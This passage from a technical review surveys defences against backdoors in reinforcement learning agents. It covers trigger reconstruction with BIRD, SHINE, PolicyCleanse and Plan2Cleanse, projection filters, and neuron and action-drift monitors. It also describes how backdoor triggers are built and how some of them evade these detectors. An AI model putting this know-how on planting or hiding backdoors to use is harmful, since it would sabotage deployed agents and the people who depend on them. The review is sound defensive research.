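The second part is meant to protect performance in clean games, using the claim that the change in return there is at most a constant times the largest KL divergence. BIRD relies on the same kind of inequality. As stated, the inequality is wrong for small changes in the policy. For example, in a game with a single move, "left" might earn 1 point and "right" nothing. If a policy goes from choosing left 50% of the time to 51%, its expected return rises by 0.01, but the divergence is only about 0.0002, a ratio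 of 50. For a change from 50% to 50.1% the ratio is 500, and it keeps growing as the change shrinks, so no constant is large enough.

A correct version uses the square root of the divergence. A policy that stays close to the old one will still perform similarly, but the protection is weaker than the original formula implies. With SHINE's limit of 0.01, the policy can move up to about 7 percentage points of probability between actions at a single step, and these shifts can add up over a long game.

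The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. The table shows the average scores that Yuan and colleagues reported for backdoored agents before and after SHINE. The Atari backdoors here had a target action.

| Setting | Trigger appearing at times, before | After SHINE | Clean, before | After SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.01 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Breakout | 16.4 | 28.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 |
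| Space Invaders | 108 | 833 | 685 | 835 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 19.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 62.0% | 92.3% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 17.9% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| Sumo | 10.4% | 32.4% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Run-to-Goal | 16.2% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 52.9% |

Several treated agents beat their earlier clean scores, so some of the improvement comes from more training. Retraining without a reconstructed trigger is therefore the fairer comparison, and SHINE beat it in all eight settings when the trigger was present. In Breakout, for example, SHINE scored 28.6 and retraining alone scored 20.4.

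Both stages of the search mattered. When Yuan and colleagues skipped selecting important time steps in Pong, the treated agent scored only 0.11 with the trigger and −0.02 in clean games. SHINE's advantage over retraining alone was also smaller for an untargeted trigger in Pong, where the two methods scored 0.53 and 0.41 with the trigger present.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Other groups have since tested both methods. In the 2026 comparison on Pong and Breakout, BIRD restored most of the lost performance. In a separate study, *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's Atari results.

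*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* reports more success. In Pong, where a perfect score is 21, agents with ordinary TrojDRL backdoors averaged 20.9 after SHINE and 20.0 after BIRD. In Breakout they scored 330 and 275. Researchers other than SHINE's developers can evidently get it to work, though perhaps only with settings that the paper and code don't make clear.

A third comparison, which also seems to support SHINE, probably adds little evidence. Yu and colleagues list clean Breakout scores for an untreated agent and five treatments, including SHINE. Each of the six is 19.94 times the corresponding score published earlier by Yuan and colleagues. In Space Invaders, the ratio is 1.054 for all six. BIRD's clean scores in three games match those in its own paper in the same way. Separately trained agents would not agree so closely, so these figures are probably rescaled versions of the published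 ones, not new measurements.

Results for other defences vary just as much between papers. For Provable Defense in Breakout, Yuan and colleagues measured a score of 2.5 and *Plan2Cleanse* reports 21.5, although the untreated agents in the two papers had nearly the same clean scores.

BIRD also ran faster than SHINE in tests by Yu and colleagues, reconstructing a trigger in 12 minutes rather than 4.8 hours. Retraining then took between one and two hours for each method. Yuan and colleagues, using an older graphics card, reported 12 hours for SHINE's reconstruction and 5 hours for its retraining.

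### When the assumptions fail

BIRD's search depends on a value network that the attacker's rewards have distorted, but the defender may not have one. A supplier may deliver the policy alone, and Chen and colleagues also consider an attacker who supplies a harmless value network with a backdoored policy. The defender could train a new value network by watching the policy play in the clean environment, but this wouldn't help the search. The new network would learn only from real rewards in games without the trigger, so nothing in its training would lead it to predict a high return from the patch.

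The distortion may also be weak. Yu and colleagues tested a kind of backdoor that keeps the false rewards within narrow bounds. On average, BIRD recovered 64% of the performance lost to it, and SHINE recovered 72%. Their figures for ordinary backdoors are 88% and 107%, but these are based partly on the scores that seem to be rescaled, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

An attacker who alters the policy after training doesn't need false rewards and can leave the value network untouched. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* tested BIRD and SHINE against one such backdoor, and both defences failed. With the trigger present, the treated agents scored about −20 in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. An untouched value network could explain BIRD's failure but not SHINE's, because SHINE doesn't use value estimates to find the trigger. The cause of SHINE's failure is unclear.

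The reward-drop test also works only if the agent plays well to begin with. If the lowest possible return is zero, $\phi$ can't fall below $-\bar\eta(\pi)/\eta_{\max}$, so an agent must normally score at least 90% of the maximum for the test to flag it. In the invented example with a maximum of 400, a mediocre backdoored agent might fall from 200 points to 10, losing 95% of its score, but $\phi$ would be only −0.475.

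Chen and colleagues recommend a different threshold for weaker agents. Dividing by the agent's own clean score would also catch this case, but it would make false alarms more likely for agents with few points to lose.

The test can miss a backdoor even in a strong agent. A trigger that halves the score gives a $\phi$ of about −0.5, which is well short of the alarm threshold. The test also can't detect harm that the reward doesn't measure. If a delivery robot's reward counts only parcels delivered on time, a trigger that makes it drive dangerously close to pedestrians may not lower its return.

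Both methods work best on a compact patch in a fixed place. Neither group trained an effective backdoor with a moving patch. In Space Invaders, an untargeted backdoor of this kind lowered the average score only from 580 to 510, and in Pong the loss was 1.2%. These attempts date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence that a moving patch can't work better. A trigger that looks like part of a normal observation would be even harder to separate from the rest of the image.

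## Finding triggers made of a sequence of events

BIRD and SHINE look for a pattern in a single observation. In a sequence trigger, every observation may be ordinary, and only their order or combination activates the backdoor. The defender has to search for a series of events and usually has to play out each candidate series against the agent to see how the agent responds.

### Moves and patterns

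In the *BACKDOORL* experiments, the events are an opponent's moves. Standing still was the main trigger, but a shift to the left or a bent arm also worked. Longer triggers generally made the backdoored agent win less often. In a race between two simulated four-legged "ants", the backdoored ant won about half of games without the trigger, 40.9% after a trigger of 5 steps, 31.7% after 10 and 5.0% after 100.

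The other kind of sequence trigger is a pattern across successive observations. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that assigns incoming jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud data centre. Their triggers are conditions on the differences in size between four to six consecutive jobs. For example, the second job might have to be slightly smaller than the first, and the third much larger than the second. No single job looks suspicious, and any customer can send jobs.

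After the trigger, the agent assigns the next three to seven jobs badly and then works normally again. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on average, and the backdoored agent kept 97.8% of a normal agent's performance.

Both kinds of backdoor rely on recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next. This memory lets the agent recognise a sequence. Because the memory fades, the backdoored agents in *BACKDOORL* lose as quickly as they can, and Yu and colleagues mostly kept both the trigger and its effect under ten steps.

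### Why the search is harder than for a patch

The number of unknowns is not the main obstacle to finding a trigger made of a sequence of moves. The simulated humanoid in these contests has 17 joints, and a move consists of one number for each, so a trigger of 25 steps has $25 \cdot 17 = 425$ unknowns. Neural Cleanse handles far more for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, where it computes 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values, 4,096 in all.

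A bigger problem is that the search has no gradient to follow. With a classifier, one backward pass through the network computes how every pixel affects the output. But an opponent's moves reach the agent only through the simulated physics, which the search treats as a black box. The defender would have to play 426 games for each adjustment to estimate the effect of 425 numbers by changing them one at a time.

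The defender also doesn't know how many steps the trigger takes. A search over 10 steps can miss a 40-step trigger, but if the defender searches over 40 steps and the trigger takes only 10, most of the computation is wasted.

The same moves can affect the agent differently depending on the starting position, because the agent sees them from a different angle or distance. Guo, Li and Liu (2022) estimate in *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that the backdoor can be activated from roughly 70% of starting states. By contrast, a patch in the corner of a Breakout frame looks the same wherever the ball is.

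Finally, the damage takes time to appear. Wang and colleagues trained policies to fail fast, but these still took an average of 40 to 63 steps to lose as humanoids and 223 as ants. The agent may not have lost any reward yet when the trigger ends.

Guo, Li and Liu altered the real trigger moves by random amounts and found that the agent's failure rate fell gradually as the alterations grew. Moves that only resemble the trigger therefore still do some harm. This makes the search more promising, because it can improve step by step from a near miss. If the backdoor reacted only to the exact sequence, trial and error would produce no useful feedback until it found that sequence.

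### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PolicyCleanse*, use reinforcement learning for the search. They train a second agent, a probing opponent, to make the suspect agent do badly. The suspect's own policy stays fixed. Each game has two phases:

- The probe moves freely for $N$ steps, with $N = 10$ against humanoids and $N = 40$ against ants.
- The probe then keeps still for $M = 50$ steps while the method adds up the suspect's reward.

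In symbols, the probe's policy, with weights $\theta$, solves

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, -\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R_T(t) \; + \; \gamma^N B \right], \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M} R_T(t)$$

where $R_T(t)$ is the suspect's reward at step $t$. The bonus $B$ is positive if the second phase shows a failure and negative if it doesn't. For ants, a failure means that $R_{\text{sum}}$ is above a threshold. The bonus has the size of the game's usual reward for winning or losing, so it tends to matter more than the small rewards along the way.

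The waiting phase allows time for the delay. Guo and colleagues found that detection improved as they lengthened this phase, up to 50 steps. Keeping the probe still also makes it harder for the probe to win by ordinary fighting, since a good agent should cope with an opponent that does nothing.

The ant threshold uses the same statistics as the anomaly index in Neural Cleanse, but it compares games instead of classes. The defender records $R_{\text{sum}}$ in 500 games against an opponent that never moves, and sets

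$$T = \operatorname{median} + 4 \cdot 1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}.$$

The required anomaly index is 4, twice the threshold in Neural Cleanse, so if the median is −20 and the MAD is 2, the cutoff is about −8.1. For humanoids, a sequence counts as a trigger if the suspect agent falls over.

Every game in a training run starts from the same random seed, which fixes the starting state. Because the trigger doesn't work from every state, the defender trains a separate probe for each of many seeds. In the 2022 version, the defender reports a backdoor if the share of successful seeds exceeds a limit such as 10%, while in the 2023 version a single success is enough.

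### What the probes found

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four settings: the race with ants, the race with humanoids, sumo wrestling, and You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which one humanoid tries to block another. Each backdoored agent had its own random trigger. Some reacted to the trigger by standing still or moving at random instead of trying to lose.

Within 2,000 training iterations, the probes found a working trigger on at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. They found none in any clean agent. With many seeds per agent, the method classified every agent correctly.

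The sumo result is weak evidence about the search. The backdoored sumo agents often failed against any unfamiliar movement, so a probe could make them fail before it had learned anything. Guo, Li and Liu suspect that these agents had fitted the normal opponent's moves too closely.

The clean agents are also a weaker control than their number suggests. According to the appendix of the 2022 paper, all the backdoored agents had recurrent networks, but the clean agents in the two races and in You-Shall-Not-Pass had networks without a memory. An agent without a memory can react only to the current situation, so after the probe stops moving, it can't still be reacting to something it saw 30 steps earlier. The lack of false alarms therefore doesn't show how often the method would flag a clean agent with a memory, which is the kind a defender would check for a sequence trigger.

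A run of 2,500 iterations took about six hours on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Successful probes usually succeeded within 1,000 iterations, or about two and a half hours.

### How many seeds a defender needs

If each seed has an independent chance $p$ of exposing the backdoor, the chance that at least one of $k$ seeds does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each seed has a probability of $p = 0.116$ of detecting the backdoor, three seeds detect it only 31% of the time, and the defender needs 38 seeds to reach 99%. At the humanoid rate of 36.6%, three seeds detect it 75% of the time, and the defender needs 11 to reach 99%.

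Yet Guo and colleagues report that three seeds were enough to detect all the backdoors in a test on 50 agents. In three of the four games in that test, a single seed succeeded about 80% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three seeds succeeds is 99.2%, which is consistent with the reported result. Neither version of the paper explains why the 80% rate is so much higher than the earlier rates of 11.6% and 36.6%.

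The low rates may come from the agents that stood still or moved at random after the trigger. These agents failed less often than the ones that tried to lose, and the probes found their triggers on fewer seeds. The three-seed test may have left these agents out. A longer search may also explain part of the gap, since *Plan2Cleanse* attributes an 80% rate for humanoids to a run of 3,000 episodes. Differences between individual agents can't explain it, because for a given average success rate, a mix of easy and hard agents needs more seeds, as extra seeds add little for the easy ones.

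In another test, of the waiting phase's length, Guo and colleagues used 60 seeds per agent. Even if each seed had only an 11.6% chance of success, 60 would give a detection rate above 99.9%. A defender who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect should plan for about 40 seeds rather than three. If the published running time is for one seed, clearing a clean ant with 38 seeds would take about nine days on one such card, though the seeds can run in parallel.

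### Correcting the recordings of failed games

Guo and colleagues repair the agent with a version of unlearning. Agents have no correct labels, so they create some from recordings of games in which a probe made the agent fail. They reset the simulator to each recorded state and look for the action that gives the highest return from there. If the defender has a clean agent for the same game, that agent can supply the actions instead. The suspect agent then learns by imitation from a mixture of these corrected recordings and recordings of its own normal games.

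Retraining the agent against the probes would be slower and harm its play against normal opponents. It would also normally require a value network, which suppliers often don't release.

For comparison, *BACKDOORL* tested further training on 1,000 normal games. This raised the win rate against the trigger by 6.8 to 15.2 percentage points in three of the four environments and lowered it by 4.9 points in the other. Another 500 passes over the data made little difference. As with the BadNets patches, training on clean examples alone did not remove the backdoor.

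The corrected recordings did better than this in every game, by at least 3 percentage points, according to Guo and colleagues. About 1,500 were enough for the humanoids, but using more than 1,000 for the ants made the result worse. The defender also needs 10,000 normal recordings for ants and 100,000 for humanoids, and must be able to change the network's weights.

### Searching through the opponent's moves with a tree

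In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues search for triggers with Monte Carlo tree search instead of a trained probe. The tree starts from the current state of the game, and each branch is a possible move by the opponent, so a path through the tree is a sequence of moves. The search tries sequences in the simulator, scores them by how much reward the suspect agent loses, and spends more time on the branches that have scored well.

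In chess the number of moves is finite, but a humanoid opponent can apply any force at any of 17 joints. The method therefore samples moves. Suppose a move is a single number between −1 and 1, and the search has tried −0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, with scores of 2, 9 and 3. Every possible move belongs to the region of the tried move nearest to it. The region of the best move, 0.1, runs from −0.25 to 0.4. The search draws its next move from the whole range with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the region of the best move. Each new move splits a region, so the samples gradually cluster where the agent does worst.

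After each trial, the method updates the estimated value of a move $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t^{(-)} + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t^{(-)}$ is the negative of the suspect's reward. The formula uses the best follow-up found so far rather than the average, because a trigger may be one sequence among thousands of harmless ones, and averaging would hide its effect. A sequence can also score high by chance, so the method replays each candidate to check that it works reliably.

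Tree search queries the agent and doesn't need its weights, but it has to return to the same game state repeatedly. If the agent has a memory, the defender must restore the memory along with the game state or replay the game from the start.

### Detection results for robots and networks

Chen and colleagues built ten backdoored agents for each environment and ran each method on 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. Besides the two races, they simulated a mobile phone network. The backdoored agent decides which base station each phone uses and with how much power. One malicious phone can set off the backdoor by sending a particular sequence of signal measurements. They sorted these network agents by how readily each one reacted to the trigger.

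The table gives the average share of seeds on which each method found a trigger.

| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ants | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Race, humanoids | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Network, highly responsive | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network, moderately responsive | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Network, minimally responsive | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

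Plan2Cleanse was clearly better except on the most responsive controllers, where the two methods were about equal. The difference matters most for the least responsive controllers. If seeds were independent and all controllers alike, Plan2Cleanse would need four seeds for a 99% chance of detection, and PolicyCleanse would need 36. In practice, PolicyCleanse might not catch up even with more seeds. Its standard deviation for these controllers is 0.133, larger than its average. If that spread reflects differences between controllers, PolicyCleanse has almost no chance against some of them, however many times the defender repeats it.

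Such rates are hard to interpret without a comparison to random search, which did as well as PolicyCleanse in the ant race. The trained probe seems to have added nothing there. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ant's narrow range of movement makes it easy to hit on a trigger by accident.

The acceptance rule, which requires an index of 4 relative to 500 random sequences, may also be too lenient for ants. If the indices were normally distributed, 1,000 random sequences would include one that extreme about 3% of the time, but random search succeeded on 59% of seeds. Either random moves sometimes set off the backdoor, or the ant's rewards include more extreme values than the rule allows for. Chen and colleagues found no triggers when they ran the full procedure on clean models, which favours the first explanation.

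The paper also reports that Plan2Cleanse needed 46 simulation steps per trigger for humanoids, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. At ten steps per sequence, 46 steps is fewer than five attempts. This figure is probably an average over many triggers found in quick succession after the first, because the first few attempts of any search are close to random, and random search almost never worked on humanoids.

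The recovered sequences only loosely resemble the real ones. For humanoids, the average distance from the real trigger was 2.5 for recovered triggers and 3.7 for normal moves. For ants, the distances were 1.9 and 2.4. The recovered triggers are closer to the real trigger than normal moves are, but this is much weaker evidence than SHINE's almost perfect overlap with patches, and it rests on a single real trigger per environment. Comparing the real trigger with harmful sequences from a clean agent would help show whether the search recovers the trigger or just finds moves that disturb the agent.

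### Replanning during the game

Plan2Cleanse monitors the opponent during the game rather than repairing the agent. When a move falls into a region that the earlier search marked as dangerous, it runs a second tree search, this time over the agent's own actions. It creates candidates by adding small random changes to the policy's action, and keeps the original action as one of them. It then simulates a few steps ahead and carries out the action with the highest estimated return. When no dangerous move appears, the agent plays exactly as before, which is why the method left clean Atari scores unchanged.

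With the trigger present, the humanoid results were:

| Humanoid agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 34.7% |
| Backdoored, after PolicyCleanse | 39.7% |
| Clean | 47.0% |
| Backdoored, with Plan2Cleanse | 53.3% |

The last figure is higher than the clean agent's, so the improvement can't come only from removing the backdoor. Looking ahead in an accurate simulator would help almost any agent. A fairer comparison would give the clean agent the same planner. The gap between the two agents would show how much harm the backdoor still does.

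PolicyCleanse had a higher win rate than Plan2Cleanse in the ant race, 40.3% against 31.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to faster dynamics and subtler triggers. The ant also takes much longer to fail than the humanoid, so a planner that looks only four or five steps ahead may not detect the harm. Retraining changes what the agent does for the rest of the game.

In the phone network, replanning kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second for the moderately and minimally responsive controllers, close to the 12.1 of a clean controller.

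Correcting an action requires computation at the moment the agent acts. Each correction for a humanoid or ant takes 500 simulated attempts of 4 steps, or 2,000 simulation steps, though the paper's list of settings gives 5 steps, which would make it 2,500. The network controller needs only 50 steps, and a correction took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for that task. Chen and colleagues don't report a time for the robots. A physical robot would also have to work out its opponent's joint forces from camera images, because the danger check compares actions, not images.

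### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary weakness

Both methods need a simulator, which robotics developers normally use to test policies anyway. The simulated opponent must be able to do whatever the real attacker might do. Chen and colleagues expect Plan2Cleanse to tolerate a moderately inaccurate simulator because it looks only a few steps ahead. The robustness tests they describe changed the reward, not the simulator. Detection stayed about as good when they added noise to the reward or withheld it until the end of the game.

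Both methods also assume that the backdoor does visible harm within the period they monitor. The cloud scheduler makes at most seven deliberately bad decisions after a trigger, which could be hard to notice in a 50-step total. Guo, Li and Liu built backdoors that made agents fail too slowly for PolicyCleanse to detect in any of the four games. These agents took 14% to 59% more steps to fail than ordinary backdoored agents. However, the backdoors were also less effective, and the test covered only one agent per game.

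Detecting a trigger depends on how harm is defined. In the humanoid race, the *BACKDOORL* trigger lowered the agent's wins from 47.1% to 9.9%, but it also lowered its losses from 52.2% to 20.8%, because most games ended in a tie. A detector that counted losses would have rated the trigger as an improvement. Plan2Cleanse lets the defender write a rule for each task that defines harm, such as a fall or a lost connection. This avoids relying on a poorly chosen reward, but the rules cover only harms that the defender has thought of.

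The hardest requirement is distinguishing a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work that fixes an agent's policy and trains an opponent to beat it. This works even on agents that nobody has tampered with, and PolicyCleanse trains its probes in nearly the same way. Neural Cleanse had a similar problem with natural backdoors in classifiers, but it could compare the classes within one network, while an agent in a two-player game has no equivalent group to compare.

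Guo and colleagues limit the problem by giving the probe only a few moves and then making it stand still. They argue that the triggers they found aren't natural weaknesses, because the search found nothing in clean agents and most of the sequences it did find lie closer to the real trigger than to normal moves. The argument would be stronger if the clean agents had also had a memory. In the ant race, the real trigger lay on the border between normal moves and the sequences they found.

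If a trusted agent with the same network design and training method is available, a defender can run the same search on it. If the search succeeds equally often on both agents, the result can't show whether the suspect agent was tampered with. The successful searches still show that an opponent can make the agent fail, which is useful to know before deploying it.

### Triggers held in observations over time

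*Plan2Cleanse* credits BIRD and SHINE with covering opponent attacks too, and both restored most of the lost win rate against *BACKDOORL*, but neither looks for an order of events. Yuan and colleagues define the trigger as a set of features common to the states in which it appears. This definition suits an opponent who stands still, since one motionless step looks much like the next, but it wouldn't describe a trigger whose movements are harmless in a different order.

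Plan2Cleanse's result on phone networks comes closest to reconstructing a trigger in observations. The controller's observations include the malicious phone's measurements, and the tree search recovered sequences that set off the backdoor. This was possible because the defender can simulate the phone and choose what it sends.

No published method appears to find triggers based on relations between successive observations, like those in the cloud scheduler. Yu and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse was designed for isolated inputs, and they leave defences to future work. *Plan2Cleanse* cites their attack but doesn't test against it.

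Random search would be unlikely to find these triggers. Job sizes in the scheduler average 200 units with a standard deviation of 20, and for one of the four triggers, fewer than one random sequence in a million meets even the first two conditions. A guided search could do better if the scheduling agent reacts partially to sequences that almost match a trigger, as the backdoored humanoids and ants do, but nobody has reported whether it does.

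This search should be easier in one respect than the search for an opponent's moves. The sizes of incoming jobs don't depend on what the agent does, so they enter its network without first passing through a physics simulation. A defender who has the weights could compute the gradient through the recurrent network over half a dozen steps, much as Neural Cleanse does for an image. The agent's earlier choices would still affect its inputs through the machines' waiting times, which it observes for nine of the ten machines.

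The result would be one set of job sizes, but the trigger is a relation between them. Adding 10 units to every job leaves the differences unchanged, so the backdoor would react to the new sequence too. One example is enough to detect the backdoor, but the defender would probably need many different examples to make the agent unlearn it. Otherwise, the agent might learn to ignore only the sizes in the example and still react to other sequences with the same relation.

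## Guarding an agent when no trigger can be reconstructed

Trigger reconstruction searches for something that normal observations don't contain, so it is unlikely to find a trigger that could belong to one, such as an ordinary object in an unusual place. The defender can instead clean each observation before the agent sees it, or watch the agent for signs that a backdoor is active.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

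Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, describe two such triggers. In Breakout, the trigger is a missing brick where the game's rules practically never produce a gap. In a simple grid world, the agent has to reach a green goal square without stepping on lava. A line of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains a separate row of three lava squares. When the row and the line form a cross, the backdoored agent walks into the lava.

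Suppose a defender searches for the smallest change to the grid-world agent's view that makes it move forward. Placing the goal square directly ahead would probably make even a clean agent do this, and it changes only one square, while the cross-shaped trigger changes five. The trigger is therefore unlikely to be the smallest change. Finding a small change that works isn't a sign of a backdoor either, because a good agent has to react to single squares. The cross can also appear in up to 25 positions in the agent's 7-by-7 view, and a fixed mask describes only one of them.

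BIRD, which looks for the patch with the highest value estimate, would have similar trouble. The attacker gave the agent the same kind of reward for the cross as for the goal, so a patch showing the goal could score as high as one showing the cross.

The missing-brick trigger is easier to reconstruct in principle, since a mask could cover one brick with the background colour. But the result would show a wall with a gap, as Breakout does for most of the game, so someone inspecting it might not recognise the trigger.

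### Cleaning each observation by projection

Provable Defense, which Bharti and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, assumes that clean observations vary only in certain directions. It removes any variation in other directions from each observation, so it doesn't need to look for a trigger.

The defender records clean observations, treats each one as a long list of numbers, and measures it as a difference from their average. The covariance of these lists gives the directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$ in which clean observations vary most. They span what the method calls the safe subspace. Before the agent sees an observation $s$, the method replaces it with its projection onto that subspace:

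$$P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (v_i^\top s)\, v_i$$

If the trigger adds a change $\delta$ at right angles to all these directions, then

$$P(s+\delta) = P(s) + P(\delta) = P(s).$$

The policy receives the same input with and without the trigger, so the trigger can't affect it. Vyas and colleagues say the method's guarantee covers all attackers who use triggers of this kind. The method is useful only if the policy also still plays well on projected observations. In the BIRD experiments, the method cut clean scores by about half, possibly because the policy played worse on those observations.

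The assumption holds for a trigger such as a white square in the corner of the Breakout screen, because those pixels never change in clean play. It fails if the trigger is a missing brick. The wall's pixels change whenever the ball breaks a brick, so the projection has to preserve such changes, including the trigger.

The experiment by Vyas and colleagues is consistent with this. With 32,768 clean observations and a safe subspace of 20,000 dimensions, the method removed the white square and preserved the agent's performance. The usual stack of four Breakout frames contains 28,224 numbers, so a subspace of that size discards about 29% of the directions. When the trigger was the missing brick, collecting more observations didn't help, and changing the number of dimensions helped only slightly, above 25,000.

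The defense needs many clean observations partly because $n$ observations can vary in at most $n-1$ directions around their average. A subspace of 20,000 dimensions therefore requires at least 20,001 of them.

The projection is also slow. Vyas and colleagues report that it ran for several days, longer than the agent's training. Yu and colleagues set it up in 56 minutes from ten episodes, but playing 1,000 episodes then took 77 minutes instead of 14.

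### Unusual activity in the agent's neurons

Vyas and colleagues next tested whether the trigger shows up inside the network even when it looks ordinary on the screen. They trained one clean and one backdoored agent in the grid world for 60 million frames each. Both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger. In the backdoored agent, many of the policy network's 256 neurons responded differently to the cross than to the goal.

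The input filter in Neural Cleanse also monitors neurons, but it needs a reconstructed trigger to choose them. Vyas and colleagues' detector uses only clean play. It records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and finds each neuron's normal range, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It then counts how many activations fall outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. A single activation outside its range isn't evidence of a trigger, since with these limits each neuron is outside its range 4% of the time in clean play.

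The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of those without it. Vyas and colleagues suggest that a human operator could take control after an alarm.

These figures are probably optimistic. They come from the best of nine detectors, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds, and only someone who has episodes with the trigger can tell which combination is best. A defender without such episodes can use clean ones to set the false alarm rate, but not to choose the combination that will catch an unknown trigger. The test also covered only one backdoored agent in one environment and did not include the Breakout trigger.

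### BehaviorGuard: shifts in the choice of actions

A user may not need to look inside the network if the backdoor changes what the agent does. BehaviorGuard records the average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each action's probability in clean play. At each step, it works out how many standard deviations the current probability $p_k$ lies from that average. Half the sum of the squares over all $K$ actions is the drift score $D$:

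$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2\right), \qquad z_k = (p_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With four actions, the average score in clean play is 2. Suppose that "left", "right" and "fire" each have an average probability of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, while "do nothing" has an average of 0.10. If the probabilities are now 0.60, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, the four terms are 9, 2.25, 2.25 and 0, and the drift score is half their sum, 6.75.

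BehaviorGuard scores a whole episode by combining the average drift score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean play. It raises an alarm if the episode's score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs should trigger a false alarm.

BehaviorGuard also corrects actions during play and, unlike the replanning in *Plan2Cleanse*, needs no simulator to do so. If the drift score stays above its 95th percentile for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's action half of the time with the action most common at that time step in clean play. The table shows the average scores that Yu and colleagues report over 1,000 rounds.

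| Game | Clean, unguarded | Clean, guarded | Trigger, unguarded | Trigger, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 465.2 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 775.1 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 1,672.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

The correction seems unlikely to produce these scores, because the reference action depends on the time step and not on the state of the game. Unless every Breakout game unfolds in the same way, the usual action at step 300 of earlier games has no connection to where the ball is now. Half of the backdoored actions also go through. Yet the guarded Breakout agent scored 53 points more with the trigger than without it, far more than chance would explain over 1,000 rounds. The detection results deserve more trust than the recovered scores until another group repeats the experiment.

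For games against an opponent, the method adds a measure of how abruptly the drift changes from step to step. In three such games, it detected 88% to 92% of episodes with the trigger at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 45% to 52% without the extra measure. The formula needs a probability for each action from a fixed list, but these games have continuous actions, which Yu and colleagues list as future work. It is unclear how they calculated the scores.

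BehaviorGuard adds little running time. Calibration takes 19 minutes, and 1,000 episodes then take 16 minutes instead of 14. Yu and colleagues warn that a new opponent or an updated policy may require fresh calibration. They have not tested it against attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

### PolicyGuard: judging single steps

PolicyGuard needs even less access to the agent. Guo and Huang assume the user can see the agent's observations and actions but not its weights or action probabilities. The user also needs a clean environment in which to record episodes, and Guo and Huang recorded 20,000 of them.

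PolicyGuard uses these recordings to train a recurrent network that summarises the game up to each step as a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, then learns to predict the final reward. PolicyGuard uses only the uncertainty, which is low when a step resembles the recorded games and high when it doesn't.

In the simplest case, the model compares a step with one reference point from clean play. If their summaries are a distance $d$ apart, the uncertainty is

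$$1 - e^{-d^2/\gamma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The uncertainty is 0 at the reference point, 0.63 at a distance of $\gamma$ and 0.98 at $2\gamma$. The real model has at least a hundred reference points.

The model takes complete episodes as input, but during play the current episode is unfinished. PolicyGuard therefore completes it with endings from recorded episodes, calculates the uncertainty for each completed version, and averages the middle half of the results. Accuracy stopped improving at about 64 endings.

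Guo and Huang tested the method on three Atari games with patch triggers and four contests with opponent triggers. The chance that a backdoored step scored higher than a clean one was about 86% in both groups. For SHINE, which works only after the episode ends, it was 82% in the Atari games and 80% in the contests.

PolicyGuard did equally well on the hard-coded backdoors that had defeated Neural Cleanse, because it only needs the agent's behaviour to change.

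PolicyGuard reports a false alarm rate for only one attack. In Pong and Breakout, it caught 75% and 80% of the backdoored steps and flagged about 10% of the clean ones. That rate is high for a method that judges every step. A normal Breakout agent in the 2019 tests lasted 613 steps on average before losing a life, so PolicyGuard would raise about 60 false alarms per life.

However, the test used only the first four steps after the trigger, and the backdoored agents usually failed only after at least seven bad steps in Atari or ten in the contests. A user could therefore wait for several alarms close together before responding.

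The paper also offers a proof that backdoored steps have higher uncertainty on average. But the proof assumes that the network's summaries of these steps lie farther from the reference points than those of clean steps, which is in doubt when the trigger is an ordinary object. Even with this assumption, the proof has a gap, because a step can be farther from every reference point and still have lower uncertainty if those points are close together.

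PolicyGuard only detects. Guo and Huang suggest combining it with a safe default action, and note that they tested it only in simulation.

### Robots that follow written instructions

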